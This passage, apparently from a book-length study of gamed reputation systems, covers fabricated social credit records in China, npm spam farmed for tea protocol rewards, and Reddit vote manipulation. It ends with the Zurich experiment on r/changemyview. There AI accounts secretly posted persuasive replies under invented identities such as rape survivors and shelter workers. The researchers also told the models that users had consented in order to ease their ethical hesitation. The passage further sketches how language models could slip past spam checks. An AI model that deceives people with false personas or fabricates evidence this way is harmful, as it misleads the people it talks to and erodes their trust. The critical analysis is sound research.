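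Public employees were far more attentive to the points. The city hospital required an A for permanent posts and a B for contractors such as security guards, and a senior staff member said she drove more carefully because of the points. The Stanford summary describes a similar pattern in "Meritown", a pseudonym that the sociologists Chuncheng Liu and Akos Rona-Tas gave to a city with the same starting score and grades. Its public servants must earn bonus points every year to remain eligible for promotion, and since 2020 volunteering has been the only way to earn them.

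Meritown's 389 rules also treat rural and urban residents differently. Rural residents face 28 percent of the penalties and get 6 percent of the chances to earn rewards, while urban residents face 12 percent of the penalties and get 48 percent of the chances. Government staff are watched more closely than anyone else and can lose points even for playing cards at work, but they also have more ways to reach AAA. Ordinary residents mostly depend on small rewards, such as two points for ten hours of volunteering. A farmer and a clerk who behave equally well can therefore end up with different scores, even if neither cheats.

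### Collecting points

The volunteering requirement gives public servants a reason to volunteer whether or not they care about the cause. The work may still be useful, but a record of 50 hours is no longer good evidence of public spirit. Points earned for one kind of behavior also offset points lost for another. In Meritown, 300 hours of volunteering earn 50 points, the same number a resident loses for abusing a family member.

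Chen and Grossklags found a cheaper way to buy points in the city of Yiwu. A charitable donation of between 3,000 and 10,000 yuan earns two points there and a larger one earns three, while a person loses one point for ignoring a traffic signal. A rich driver can therefore offset two offences by donating 3,000 yuan. If the city counts each donation separately, people can also earn more points by splitting their gifts, since three gifts of 3,000 yuan bring six points and a single gift of 9,000 brings two.

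These donations are real contributions, because a charity does get the money. There is little evidence that residents invent good deeds. Chen and Grossklags point out that published rules give people an opportunity to game the system, but they worked from policy documents and report no case of a resident doing so. They also argue that the technology behind social credit makes it harder to game. That may be true of data that comes straight from the traffic police. It is much less convincing for volunteering and neighbourly help, since MERICS found that the schemes relied heavily on human reports and often used little more than Excel sheets and the messaging app WeChat.

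### Officials who write the record

The best evidence of fabrication is about the record-keepers. Liu (2025), in *Metricocracy*, a talk based on fieldwork inside a social credit bureaucracy, describes "selective data production and widespread fabrication". The state wanted far more data than its staff could collect, so they gathered some and made up some. Local officials and citizens kept up the performance together while admitting in private that it was futile. Liu argues that the system survives because it advances officials' careers.

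*Governing Everything*, his dissertation on Meritown, reaches a similar conclusion. Officials there collected data only from selected groups, and the data reflected what they needed as evidence of good governance. Liu compares the result to a zoo that people mistake for the wild. His research in Meritown included more than 100 interviews and observation in three communities, which is much stronger evidence than a reading of the rules. It cannot show how common fabrication is elsewhere, and officials in a celebrated model city have unusual reason to look successful. The habit is not limited to China. *The State's Politics of "Fake Data"* (Liu and boyd, 2026) compares a Chinese street-level agency with the US Census Bureau and finds staff in both who care more about a record's effect than its accuracy.

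Yang's village may show a gentler kind of selective recording. In the first year of the scheme, nobody there lost a point for bad behaviour, although the rules covered littering and neglect of elderly parents. Perhaps everyone behaved, but it seems at least as likely that the woman keeping the records preferred to write down good behaviour because she had to go on living among her neighbours.

Officials also have a score to protect. The central government rates every city out of 100, ranks the cities monthly and publishes only the top of the list. The rules for 2026 appear in the Huanan County government's *《城市信用监测预警指标（2026年版）》责任分工*, which assigns each indicator to the local offices responsible for it. A city gets one point for each of five central policy documents it reposts on its website. A larger city gets up to six points for holding 120 publicity events about honesty in 12 months, and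 it may submit web links so that the monitors find them all.

The same rules deduct 10 points a month for three months from a city that falsifies material. A city that holds no events and invents 120 gains 6 points in the monthly ranking and risks losing 30, so it comes out ahead on average if the monthly chance of being caught is below 20 percent. The central government evidently expects some cheating, but the size of the penalty does not show how much occurs.

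Officials can also use the score against people who make trouble for them. In July 2018 Rongcheng published credit rules for petitioners, who appeal to higher authorities when their local government has failed them. Petitioning is legal, but it embarrasses local officials. Under the rules, petitioners lose 50 points for petitioning near a major government meeting and get an automatic D for doing so in "sensitive areas" of Beijing. A man named Gao, who had sent more than 1,000 online letters about his mother's medical dispute, lost 950 points, 10 for each of 95 complaints that the city judged spiteful. This resembles an attack on a rival's reputation, except that the attackers run the system. The case is well documented because the city published the rule. MERICS also warns that local discretion leaves room for personal influence. That is plausible, but MERICS gives no example of an official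 selling or trading points.

Discretion also affects which groups officials pursue. Tsai, Wang and Lin found in *Hobbling Big Brother* that local officials chose the easier parts of the national plan to limit their political risk. In one city, they considered it safer to promote integrity among businesses than among civil servants or the general public.

### Paying to get off a blacklist

Companies have a stronger reason than individuals to clean up a record, because they can lose government contracts over a bad one. Caixin's *In Depth* (2020) describes how the owner of a pet products store cleared his. Officials in Wenzhou had fined him 10,000 yuan for selling veterinary drugs without a licence and posted the case on Credit China. A company then offered to erase the record for 1,800 yuan. He took a short course, sat a test on his phone, and a few days later the entry was gone.

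This trade was legal. Rules from 2019 let companies shorten their time on a list by showing that they had complied with the penalty and, for serious violations, by taking training. The government had approved 13 companies to provide the training and found 62 qualified to issue certificates. Courses lasted three or four hours and cost between 1,700 and 8,000 yuan, plus up to 1,000 for the certificate. One provider's test had 20 multiple-choice questions and required 12 correct answers, which candidates could look up online. Officials told Caixin that most businesses used free government courses, and that companies needed a way to clear their records because a record could shut them out of essential services.

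Both points are reasonable, but they don't explain why a quiz about government policy counted as evidence of better conduct. Caixin's most troubling case was a hazardous-waste company that had paid a 690,000-yuan fine for its role in a poisoning that killed five people. After the company restored its credit status, Caixin could no longer find the penalty on the relevant Credit China sites. Procurement law excludes bidders with a significant offence in the previous three years, and procurement officers use those sites to check. Caixin found no evidence that the company had bid too early, but it showed that a company could remove the information officials would need to catch an early bid.

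Agencies also sell fraudulent "credit repair" for bank credit reports, a separate system of loan records that the central bank oversees. Caixin's *China Cracks Down on Credit-Repair Agencies as Cheating Grows* (2022) reported on firms that charged borrowers to remove unpaid debts from their reports, which no agency can do at will. The business revived after the central bank announced that it would, as a one-off measure, clear records of small debts that borrowers had repaid by the end of March 2026. Agencies quoted 4 or 5 percent of the total debt to clear records that the policy did not cover, according to Huanqiu's *4%债务抽成“代清逾期”“修复信用”*. The main victims were the customers, so these cases are weak evidence of how people game social credit.

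### The 2026 repair rules

The National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, issued new credit-repair rules in November 2025, which took effect on 1 April 2026. The rules sort bad records by severity. Credit China normally does not publish minor records, and when it does, it may show them for at most three months. General records, such as those for large fines, stay up for between three months and a year, and serious ones for between one and three years. A company can apply for removal only after the minimum period.

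Under the new Measures, applications go through Credit China, which passes each one to the authority that made the record. Applicants must prove that they have corrected their conduct and met their obligations, and sign a public pledge that their documents are genuine. Training certificates are no longer a standard requirement. Credit China's operators may not charge a fee, and China's State Council has told local governments to open counters where staff help with the paperwork. These changes remove most of the reasons to pay an agency.

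The rules also punish forgery. A company that submits false material gets a new public record lasting three years and cannot apply to repair the old one during that time, according to *Corporate Reputation in China*, a guide by the law firm CMS. This penalty deters companies with serious records less than those with general ones. A company with a one-year general record that submits forged proof after three months could leave the list nine months early, but exposure would keep it there for another 36. Forging therefore shortens its expected time on the list only if the chance of exposure is below 25 percent. A company with a three-year serious record can apply after one year and leave 24 months early, so forging shortens its expected time if the chance of exposure is below about 67 percent. These figures assume that the old record would lapse on schedule, and they leave out the criminal charges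 that forgers may also face.

The authority that imposed the penalty still decides whether the company has reformed. It knows the case best, but its city may benefit if it approves the company. Under the 2026 city indicators, a city earns up to four points for having few companies with penalties on display. In a city with 100,000 companies, clearing one company's record adds about 0.0007 points at most, while each careless approval that the national centre rejects loses the city 0.3. That should discourage careless approvals, although the deductions stop at two points in total.

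Beijing has also limited personal credit scores. Policy opinions issued by the central leadership in March 2025 allow local governments to use personal credit evaluations as a reference for giving rewards, but forbid them to include private information or anything unrelated to credit. Credit China generally does not publish individuals' bad records. The trend is the opposite for companies. Xinhua's *China to set up framework for corporate credit evaluation* (2026) reports a plan to unify company evaluations and make them more useful to lenders. If both policies hold, companies will have more reason to game their scores, while individuals will have less.

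### What AI could fake

Unlike citation sellers, who could invent authors freely, a resident of Rongcheng cannot invent a second person to vouch for them, because each score is tied to a national identity number. That number serves the purpose that proof of personhood is meant to serve online. Companies have unified numbers too, and the authorities can penalise both a blacklisted company and its legal representative, so an offender cannot easily start again under a new name. In terms of the inequality for when faking is worthwhile, the state has made extra accounts very hard to get, leaving only the content of the record to fake.

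Neither Liu's fieldwork nor Caixin's reporting includes a case of AI-made evidence, so its likely effects can only be inferred. Image generators could produce photographs of a volunteer clean-up that never happened, and language models could write the sign-in sheet and the thank-you letter. A city short of publicity events could fill its website with plausible accounts of invented ones in an afternoon. These fakes would probably help officials more than residents, because officials control how evidence enters the record. Where staff already fabricate data by hand, AI would mainly save them time.

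AI would make less difference where the record-keeper can see the act or already holds the data. Yang could walk to the playground and look at the basketball hoop, and a forged document doesn't change a court's own files. Credit repair is more exposed to forged evidence, because an authority normally has seven working days to decide after it accepts an application. It can check its accounts to see whether a company has paid its fine, but it has to send an inspector to find out whether a workshop installed the ventilation shown in its photographs.

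## The tea protocol: paying open-source authors by a computed score

The tea protocol, a cryptocurrency project for open-source software, tried to use a formula to determine which contributions count, a decision that officials make in Chinese social credit. Programmers who give code away earn standing among their peers but often no money. Tea planned to compute a score for every project's standing and pay its authors in TEA tokens based on that score. Max Howell, who wrote the popular installation tool Homebrew and made nothing from it, founded the project in 2021 with the blockchain developer Timothy Lewis.

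### How teaRank works

Programmers usually build on packages, which are bundles of reusable code that other people publish in public registries. The largest registry is npm, for the JavaScript language, which held about 3.9 million packages in March 2025. When one package uses another, its author records the dependency by adding one line to a file. Dependencies can have dependencies of their own, so hundreds of thousands of packages can depend, directly or indirectly, on one small package.

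*A Decentralized Protocol for Open-Source Developers to Capture the Value They Create* (Howell, Borrel and colleagues), tea's white paper, compares open source to a tower of bricks. Donors know the bricks at the top and forget those at the bottom, which support all the others. The paper rejects paying by the number of installations because people could buy them. It prefers dependencies, assuming that programmers select them carefully, but a dependency, like a citation, takes almost no effort to add.

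The score, teaRank, builds on PageRank, the algorithm Google developed to rank web pages. Applied to software packages, PageRank models someone who starts at a random package, moves to one of its dependencies, then to one of that package's dependencies, and sometimes starts again elsewhere. PageRank measures how often this person lands on each package. A package therefore scores well when many others depend on it, especially if those packages score well themselves.

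Wyss, De Carli and Davidson (2025), in *Spilling the Tea*, note that tea has not published teaRank's exact formula. Ordinary PageRank is close enough to show the problem. In its simplest form, every package starts with 1 point and receives a share of the points of each package that depends on it:

score = 1 + 0.85 × (for each dependent, its score ÷ the number of packages it depends on)

Suppose a programmer publishes a useful package, and ten real projects depend on it and on nothing else. No other project depends on those ten, so each scores 1, and the useful package scores 1 + 0.85 × 10 = 9.5.

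A spammer publishes a thousand empty packages and makes each depend on the next, in a ring. Every package has one dependent with the same score, so the score s satisfies s = 1 + 0.85s, which gives 6.67. Each empty package scores less than the useful one, but together they score 6,667, about 700 times the useful package's score. The spammer can also concentrate the points by making 999 packages depend on a single hub and the hub depend on all of them. The hub then scores 3,064, and the total is still 6,667.

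Wyss and her co-authors describe one of tea's several defences, a cap called κ on the share of a package's influence that it can pass to its dependencies. The cap does the same job as the 0.85 in the formula. It is meant to stop the owner of a popular package from enriching their own empty packages by listing them as dependencies. This works because a package passes on the same total whether it lists one dependency or a hundred. The cap is much less effective against the spammer with a thousand packages.

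| | Cap 0.85 | Cap 0.45 | Cap 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful package | 9.5 | 5.5 | 2 |
| Spammer's hub | 3,064 | 565 | 102 |
| All 1,000 empty packages | 6,667 | 1,818 | 1,111 |
| Spammer's total ÷ useful package | 702 | 331 | 556 |

Lowering the cap reduces the hub's score, but it also reduces the score of the useful package, which earned most of its points from its dependents. Even at 0.45, the best cap tea could choose in this example, the spammer has about 330 times the useful package's score, because every package gets 1 point for existing, whatever the cap.

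Tea also used a logarithmic scale, which compresses high scores. If rewards followed the base-10 logarithm of the scores in the first column, the hub would earn 3.6 times as much as the useful package, but the ring of a thousand would earn about 840 times as much. A minimum score, which the white paper also proposes, could exclude the ring. The spammer could then rearrange the same thousand packages into 50 groups of 20, each with a hub that scores 62.

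Tea's other defence was to monitor how quickly each registered package gained dependents. A thousand that appear overnight are easy to spot, but Wyss and her co-authors point out that a patient spammer can time the releases to look like natural growth. Suppose the limit were 10 percent growth a week, a figure invented for this example. A spammer who began with ten packages and stayed just under the limit would have a thousand in about 49 weeks. An honest author could exceed the limit simply because a popular project had adopted their package.

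### The first wave

Tea opened a trial version of its network on 21 February 2024. The trial tokens had no value, but participants earned points that tea planned to make redeemable later. To register a project, its owner added a file named tea.yaml, which contained the address of a cryptocurrency wallet.

The first cheats tried to claim other people's work. DevClass, a news site for programmers, reported that strangers were asking popular projects to accept a tea.yaml file containing the strangers' own wallets. The projects included Node.js, Grafana and Ghost, a publishing tool that tea had shown in an introductory video. Howell apologised, and tea began to check that anyone who registered a project was one of its listed contributors. This was a sensible fix for impersonation, but it didn't stop spammers from registering empty packages they had created themselves, because they were genuine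 contributors to those packages.

The security company Phylum noticed that the number of new npm packages per day had already risen to more than seven times its usual level. Its *Digital Detritus* reported 13,375 npm packages registered with tea and concluded that nearly all were spam. Spammers also published unregistered packages solely to depend on the registered ones, as in the hub example above.

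Phylum traced one such hub through tea's chat server, where a user named Jack had complained that he could not collect a reward. His payment address led to an npm package named far-web3-neck, which had 7,721 dependents, and to an account that had posted a script for publishing packages in bulk while cycling through npm access keys. Phylum thinks Jack was a fake account, one of hundreds or possibly thousands.

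Another developer, who went by One Dionys, published 13,995 packages. The developer told the security company Sonatype that they had hoped to make a useful, popular package and had wondered whether many dependencies would raise its search ranking. According to Sonatype's *Devs flood npm with 15,000 packages to reward themselves with Tea 'tokens'*, the developer also said the experiment had earned no tea rewards. This explanation may be partly true, but every package contained a tea.yaml file, which has no effect on search rankings.

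By August 2024 there was much more spam. Phylum's *The Great npm Garbage Patch* (2024) examined a random sample of 900 of the roughly 890,000 packages that first appeared on npm after February. The company estimated that between 613,000 and 667,000 of them, around 70 percent, were tea spam. On 8 April alone people published more than 48,000 packages, compared with 1,500 on a normal working day.

Registries that had never agreed to take part had to clean up the spam. Socket's *tea.xyz spam plagues npm and RubyGems package registries* describes how RubyGems, the registry for the Ruby language, had to delay updates to its index while staff removed empty packages. DevClass' *Npm overflowing with Tea spam* quotes Maciej Mensfeld of the RubyGems security team complaining of attempts that "divert our resources and undermine trust". Developers had some reason to worry too. Phylum found a package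 that appeared on npm's website to depend on the popular package axios, but its code pulled in a spam package instead.

### 98.6 percent

The best measurement of tea spam comes from Wyss and De Carli's team, computer scientists at the universities of Kansas and Calgary. They searched a copy of npm that they had maintained for more than five years, as it stood on 17 March 2025, and found 50,953 packages with a tea.yaml file. Another 484,595 packages depended on one of those, directly or indirectly, so tea's scoring reached almost 14 percent of npm.

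The team flagged a package as likely spam if it met three conditions:

- Its author first published it in 2024 or later.
- It had no more than 350 downloads a week, the number that npm's maintainers attribute to automated copying.
- It contained a tea.yaml file or depended on a package that the filter had already flagged.

The filter caught 50,251 of the 50,953 registered packages (98.6 percent) and about 149,000 of their dependents. A second pass over other packages by the same authors added 7,744, for a total of 207,101.

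These conditions would also flag an honest beginner who published a small package in 2024, registered it and found no users, so the true share of spam is probably a little lower. But the other evidence fits mass production. Only 2.68 percent of the flagged packages had a file layout that no other flagged package shared, compared with 73.64 percent of the likely legitimate ones and 49 percent of a random sample from npm. The flagged packages came from only 5,442 accounts, which had published an average of 38 each, compared with two for legitimate authors.

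The total is far below Phylum's estimate of more than 600,000, but both could be right because they used different criteria. Phylum judged a sample by hand and counted anything with the usual marks of tea farming, such as a gibberish name. The universities' team counted only packages it could link to a registered package through dependencies or a shared author.

The team then mapped which accounts' packages depended on which others and used a standard algorithm to find 227 clusters of accounts, which together had published 88.3 percent of the spam. One cluster of 157 accounts published 38,064 packages, and another of only four accounts published 7,224. The team thinks many of these accounts belonged to the same people, which would make this a Sybil attack. The map cannot prove this, because separate people who agreed to build on each other's worthless work would produce the same pattern.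 *Wash-building in contribution protocols is not a Sybil problem* points out that such people would also pass any identity check.

Most established authors did not register. Of the roughly 16,300 npm packages with more than 100,000 downloads a week, only seven were registered. Those seven account for almost all of the legitimate packages in the count, because so much other software depends on them. So the formula did identify important code when its authors registered. Other authors may not have wanted their names next to the spam, or they may have had no interest in cryptocurrency.

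### 150,000 more packages

In late October 2025 Amazon's security researchers began using a new detection rule and AI on npm. By 12 November they had found more than 150,000 packages linked to tea farming. AWS's *Amazon Inspector detects over 150,000 malicious packages linked to token farming campaign* ranks this among the largest package floods in open-source registry history. The packages had little or no original code, predictable names and circular dependencies.

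Burckhardt (2025), in *Another Round of TEA Protocol Spam Floods npm*, explains that each package contained a script that repeatedly publishes copies under invented names, but only if somebody deliberately launches it. Had the script started by itself on another computer, it would have crashed while looking for a missing file. This explanation of the code makes his account more convincing than Amazon's description of the packages as self-replicating, or the news reports that called them a worm, meaning a program that spreads by itself. He traced the packages to about a dozen accounts created for the purpose. Npm has since removed up to 150,000 of the packages.

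That November, tea halted rewards for the affected period and promised new rules against spam. There is little public sign of those rules. The protocol's own code repositories received five changes between December 2025 and February 2026 and none from then until mid-June, although a contributor kept updating tea's copies of other projects' blockchain software. Tea may have worked on the rules in private.

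### The token

Tea launched its token anyway. In a May 2026 press release, it called itself a "software verification layer for the agentic era" that would let people check what AI agents had built. Trading opened on 4 June. The token's price fell by 75 percent in the first official hour, and within a week it was around $0.00007, 86 percent less than buyers had paid in a public sale the previous September. CoinGecko's *Tea Protocol* later put the price at about $0.000034, which values all 100 billion tokens at $3.4 million.

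The collapse is weak evidence about teaRank, because every buyer from the September sale was free to sell at once, only 2 percent of the tokens were available for trading against dollars, and cryptocurrencies generally fell that week. But it exposes a problem with tea's funding. Tea planned to pay authors from a fixed pool of its own tokens, and the companies that use the software paid nothing into that pool. An author's income therefore depended on what speculators would pay for a token, however much software relied on the author's work.

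The token also let people use money to influence standing. Blockworks' *Tea Protocol*, a disclosure filing from before the launch, describes staking, which means locking up tokens to support a package, as a way to influence teaRank. An investor with many tokens could therefore raise a package's score without using the package.

### Scripts now, language models later

Amazon used AI to find the spam packages, but none of the researchers who examined them describes the spammers using a language model. The spammers published the packages using word lists and a loop. A script in one package joined two random words from lists of adjectives, animals and colours and added a fixed ending, producing names like beneficial_cougar_z3n. OSV's *MAL-2025-111150* (2025), Amazon's record for one of the November packages, lists publishing scripts that generate random Indonesian-themed names.

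The inequality for when faking pays includes four costs or penalties, and here all of them were close to zero before language models were involved. An npm account is free, copying a package costs nothing, and a blocked spammer loses only the account. People will fake under those conditions for almost any reward, even points that may one day be worth something. Generating each package with a language model would have cost more than copying one.

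Language models become useful to spammers once someone starts checking what packages contain. Wyss and her co-authors recommend looking for empty, cloned or template code, and a model can defeat all three checks by writing different code, documentation and tests for every package. If each package cost five cents to write, a thousand would cost $50. Even without AI, spammers had already put working code in their packages. Sonatype found that One Dionys had copied bits of working code from real projects, and eSecurity Planet's *How 43,000 NPM Spam Packages Hid in Plain Sight for Two Years* reports that many packages from the later campaign contained working website templates.

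A package written by a model could convert dates or resize images correctly and still be worthless, because thousands of packages already do the same. A reviewer would then have to judge whether anyone wants the package, which takes longer than noticing that it is empty. The white paper planned for human reviewers, called tea tasters, who would stake tokens on their verdicts and lose some if they were wrong. Spending ten minutes on each of the 50,953 registered packages would take one person more than four years of full-time work. Phylum also saw nothing to stop spammers from reviewing their own spam under another account.

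Evidence of use is harder to produce with a language model, which can write a package but cannot make strangers install it. Download counts are only a partial safeguard, because people have already inflated them on npm with automated requests. A well-written package is also more likely than an empty one to attract a real project as a dependent, and under a stricter formula a few real dependents could count for more than a thousand fake ones.

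### Was the formula to blame?

A supporter of paying by reputation can argue, with good reason, that tea simply had a bad formula. Giving every package a point for existing amounts to paying people to create packages, and spam was an old problem for PageRank. *Graph Ranking and the Cost of Sybil Defense* (2018) treats the contest between a ranker and a spammer as a two-person game. It proves how well Min-PPR, a variant of PageRank, resists spam and how far it distorts the ranking, and it works out which pages the ranker should watch most closely. Howell and his co-authors acknowledge in tea's white paper that PageRank's defences had worked less well on open-source packages than on web pages, and they promise a separate technical paper on how tea would isolate spam.

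A better formula would have given the starting point only to projects that tea had reason to trust, in this case the ten real ones. The useful package would then score 0.85 × 10 = 8.5. The ring of a thousand would score nothing, even if it added ten thousand more packages, because no trusted project depends on any of its members.

A deposit is a less effective fix. Under the white paper's design, maintainers stake part of the rewards the protocol has already paid them, so a new spammer risks no money of their own. Charging $20 per registration would make a ring of a thousand packages cost $20,000, but a spammer with a hub needs to register only the hub. The other 999 packages sit on npm, which is free and outside tea's control. About three quarters of the spam the universities' team counted was not registered with tea.

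But the formula does not explain why the flood began when it did. Npm had recorded dependencies for years, and having many dependents already carried some prestige, yet the surge in empty packages started in February 2024, the month tea first offered points for them. Legitimate packages in the universities' data appeared at a fairly steady rate before and after. The surge seems to have required both the bad formula, which made faking free, and the prospect of payment, which gave people a reason to do it.

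Starting from trusted projects would also hurt newcomers, because a useful package by an unknown author would score zero until a trusted project adopted it. Howell and his co-authors worried about starving new packages even under their own, more open scheme. Somebody would also have to choose the trusted projects, but tea wanted to avoid a central authority.

Maintainers of trusted projects could charge more for adding a dependency as the rewards grow. If one of the ten real projects added a package from the spammer's ring as a second dependency, the ring's total would rise from zero to 2.8, a third of what the useful package earns. Adding a dependency takes one line in a file, about as much work as adding a reference to a paper, and Ibrahim's team bought references for $6 each.

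## Votes and karma on Reddit, Digg and Moltbook

A vote on Reddit takes only an account and a click, whereas a bought citation has to appear in a paper and a bought dependency in a package. Reddit is a discussion site divided into thousands of forums called subreddits, which unpaid moderators run. Users post links, questions and opinions, and anyone with an account can vote posts and comments up or down.

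### What a vote does

A vote moves a post or comment up or down the page, which affects how many people see it, and changes the author's karma. Users can't spend karma, but many subreddits automatically hold back posts from accounts that are new or have little of it, and a few private ones admit only accounts with a great deal. Readers can also check a stranger's total before deciding whether to believe them.

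Reddit published much of its code until 2017. The ranking formula in that code gives each post with a positive score a rank of

log₁₀(score) + t ÷ 45,000

where the score is upvotes minus downvotes and t is the time of posting, in seconds after a fixed date. A score of 10 adds 1 to the rank, a score of 100 adds 2, and 45,000 seconds is twelve and a half hours. A new post starts with a score of 1, from its author's own vote. Nine more votes lift it as much as posting it twelve and a half hours later would have done, and it then takes another 90 votes to lift it that much again. Reddit has changed its ranking since, but on any site with a similar formula the first few votes matter most, and a cheat needs very few accounts to supply them.

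Early votes also attract later ones. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) cites a randomised experiment by Muchnik and colleagues (2013) in which a single upvote made further upvotes 32 percent more likely. A few false votes can therefore attract real ones, which a site has no grounds to remove.

### Vote rings and second-hand accounts

A vote ring is a group of accounts that vote for one another's posts, like authors who cite each other. If 30 accounts each post ten times and upvote all of one another's posts, each account collects 290 upvotes without any from outside the ring. The accounts may belong to 30 people who have agreed to help each other or to one person. Sites look for accounts that keep voting together, much as the Maastricht team looked for identical reference lists, so a careful ring also votes for strangers' posts.

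Other people sell votes, or accounts that already have a history. Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026) lists sellers' prices on 2 November 2026. An upvote cost two cents, a new account about nine cents, and an account registered in 2022 about 55 cents. A single post from an account with at least 500 karma cost $15. These are asking prices, so they don't show how many people pay them, but they suggest that buyers value an account's history. A karma total is supposed to be evidence of how an account's owner has behaved, but after a sale it reflects the previous owner's behaviour.

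People manipulated Reddit before AI agents arrived. In 2017 a Forbes journalist, Jay McGregor, paid an agency $200 to push a fake story up the site. Building a reputation from nothing used to be harder, because a person had to write comments that strangers liked. In 2018 Reddit banned 944 accounts that it tied to the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation that ran political influence campaigns. Only 282 of the accounts had earned any karma, and Reddit's routine moderation had already removed 145 of those 282.

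### The Zurich experiment

Language models can now write the comments. The fullest test took place on r/changemyview, a subreddit with almost 4 million users, where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes the poster's view, the poster awards its author a delta (Δ). The forum bans undisclosed AI comments, but from November 2024 to March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich posted them without telling the posters or the moderators.

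The researchers' draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes the method. One model discarded posts that required knowledge of events after 2023. Software then randomly assigned each remaining post to one of three versions of the commenter. A generic version saw only the post. A personalised version also received another model's guesses about the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, based on their last 100 posts and comments. The third version used a model that the researchers had trained further on comments that had won deltas.

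In each case the software drafted 16 replies, and a model judged them in a knockout tournament. A researcher checked the comments for harmful content, and an account posing as an ordinary user posted the winning reply after a random delay of ten minutes to three hours. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, all much weaker than those of late 2026.

The accounts commented on 1,061 posts in four months. The researchers dropped every post that had since disappeared, which left 478.

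| Who commented | What the commenter worked from | Comments that won a delta | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised AI | The post and guesses about the poster | 18.0% | 13–25% |
| Generic AI | The post | 16.8% | 12–23% |
| AI trained on past winners | The post | 9.0% | 5–14% |
| Human users | Whatever they chose | 2.7% | 2–3% |

The average human comment is a low bar because the average includes careless ones, so the researchers also compared the AI with individuals who had commented at least 30 times in the previous year. The personalised version did better than 99 percent of them, and better than 98 percent of the experts, who had also earned at least 30 deltas before that year. The accounts also earned more than 10,000 karma from their comments. That averages about 300 each, a decent start for anyone farming reputation, based on the 33 accounts in an archive of comments the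 moderators later released.

Sources disagree about the total number of comments. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) reports 1,532 in the archive, while The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* gives 1,783 comments and 137 deltas. The draft's count of posts is lower, possibly because it dates from before the experiment ended.

### How far to trust the result

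The missing posts are the most obvious weakness. More than half of the 1,061 disappeared, and the AI's comments may have affected which ones. People might have deleted discussions because a reply annoyed them, which would make the AI look more persuasive than it was, or because they were embarrassed at losing the argument, which would make it look less persuasive.

If the three groups were equal in size, the 478 surviving posts produced about 70 deltas. Even if none of the 583 missing posts would have produced any, the AI's success rate would be about 70 out of 1,061, or 6.6 percent, still more than twice the human rate. The Decoder's totals, which cover all the comments, give 7.7 percent. The AI therefore appears to have beaten the average commenter, though it may not have been "six times as persuasive".

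A delta is also a loose measure of persuasion. *Change My View?* (2026), an analysis of the same forum, distinguishes full reversals, modified views, and concessions in which posters admit that a reply made a good point but keep their opinion. All three can earn a delta. Nobody checked whether posters still held their new views a month later.

The comments were also full of lies. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes accounts that posed as a male survivor of statutory rape, a Black man critical of Black Lives Matter and a worker at a domestic violence shelter. According to The Decoder, another claimed to have been a surrogate mother while arguing against a ban on paid surrogacy. Jaidka and Ahmed used a language model to label every comment in the archive. About 43 percent contained a first-person claim of identity, 65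 percent appealed to personal experience, and three quarters cited outside sources such as laws or research. Earlier studies of the forum found that most human counter-arguments contained no claim to authority, but Jaidka and Ahmed did not compare the AI comments with human ones from the same discussions.

The experiment cannot separate how much of the models' success came from their arguments and how much from invented testimony. The distinction matters a great deal for a reputation system. A model that wins deltas with better arguments has made a real contribution, even if it broke the rules by hiding what it was. But nobody would have granted a model standing for claiming to have survived a rape had they known the truth.

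Controlled studies suggest that AI can persuade without a false life story. In a preregistered trial by Salvi and colleagues, which Jaidka and Ahmed cite, people debated either another person or GPT-4. When the two sides were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 with personal information about its opponent was more persuasive 64.4 percent of the time. Its advantage shrank without that information. But the trial measured agreement immediately after a structured debate, which is fairly different from an argument on Reddit.

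*AI can change political opinions* (Petrova, 2025) reports on two later and larger studies, published in Science and Nature. Chatbots shifted people's views on candidates and policies, often by more than television advertisements did, mainly by supplying large numbers of facts, some of them fabricated. Tailoring arguments to the listener mattered less. That fits the Reddit result, where profiling the poster added only 1.2 percentage points and the intervals for the personalised and generic versions overlap almost completely. A cheat may therefore not need to research the target at all, so persuasion takes even less effort.

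Removing fake votes would have done nothing about the Zurich accounts because, as far as anyone knows, their deltas and upvotes came from real people who meant them. The accounts combined two of the four attacks, persuasion and false identities. AI made the persuasion easier, since each reply used to require a skilled writer.

### The ethics dispute

A Zurich ethics committee reviewed the plan for the Reddit study in April 2024. According to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*, it called the study "exceptionally challenging" and recommended that the researchers tell participants as much as possible and comply fully with Reddit's rules. The university says that the lead researcher left in September and began the study only afterwards, and that the researchers are therefore responsible for it. A spokeswoman quoted by the AI Incident Database said the committee's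 advice was not binding.

The researchers wrote to the moderators in March 2025, after they had finished collecting data. On 26 April the moderators told the forum about the experiment in a post that AI Incident Database's *META* (2025) reproduces. They objected to the broken rules, the invented traumas and the profiling of people who had never agreed to it. They also complained that the ethics committee had approved "values based arguments" and that the researchers switched to personalised ones without consulting it again. The Decoder found that the researchers had also deceived the models, telling them in the instructions that the users had given informed consent, "so do not worry about ethical implications or privacy concerns". Presumably the researchers expected the models to be less willing without that assurance.

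The researchers replied that nobody could study the question realistically if the posters knew, and that its importance to society justified breaking the rules. The university formally warned the lead researcher but declined to oppose publication because it judged the risks minimal and the insights important. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reported that Ben Lee, Reddit's top lawyer, called the experiment "deeply wrong", both legally and morally. Reddit banned the accounts and announced legal demands. The researchers then apologised and decided not to publish.

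The researchers were right that warning each poster would have spoiled the experiment, but they could still have asked the moderators to agree on the forum's behalf without any poster knowing. The moderators had helped other research teams before and say they would have refused this one, but a likely refusal doesn't justify not asking. The moderators' claim that the study added nothing new is weaker. They point out that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions, which harmed nobody there. But the posters in that copy couldn't reply or award a delta, so the test couldn't show how people respond to a persuasive stranger they believe is human.

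The accounts also harmed people they never argued with. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes Sarah Gilbert of Cornell University, who asked whether people would still trust that they weren't talking to bots, and whether the forum could serve its purpose if they didn't. One reader commented that they would become unpersuadable if such accounts were common. That reaction is reasonable, but it also makes the experience of real survivors and shelter workers count for less.

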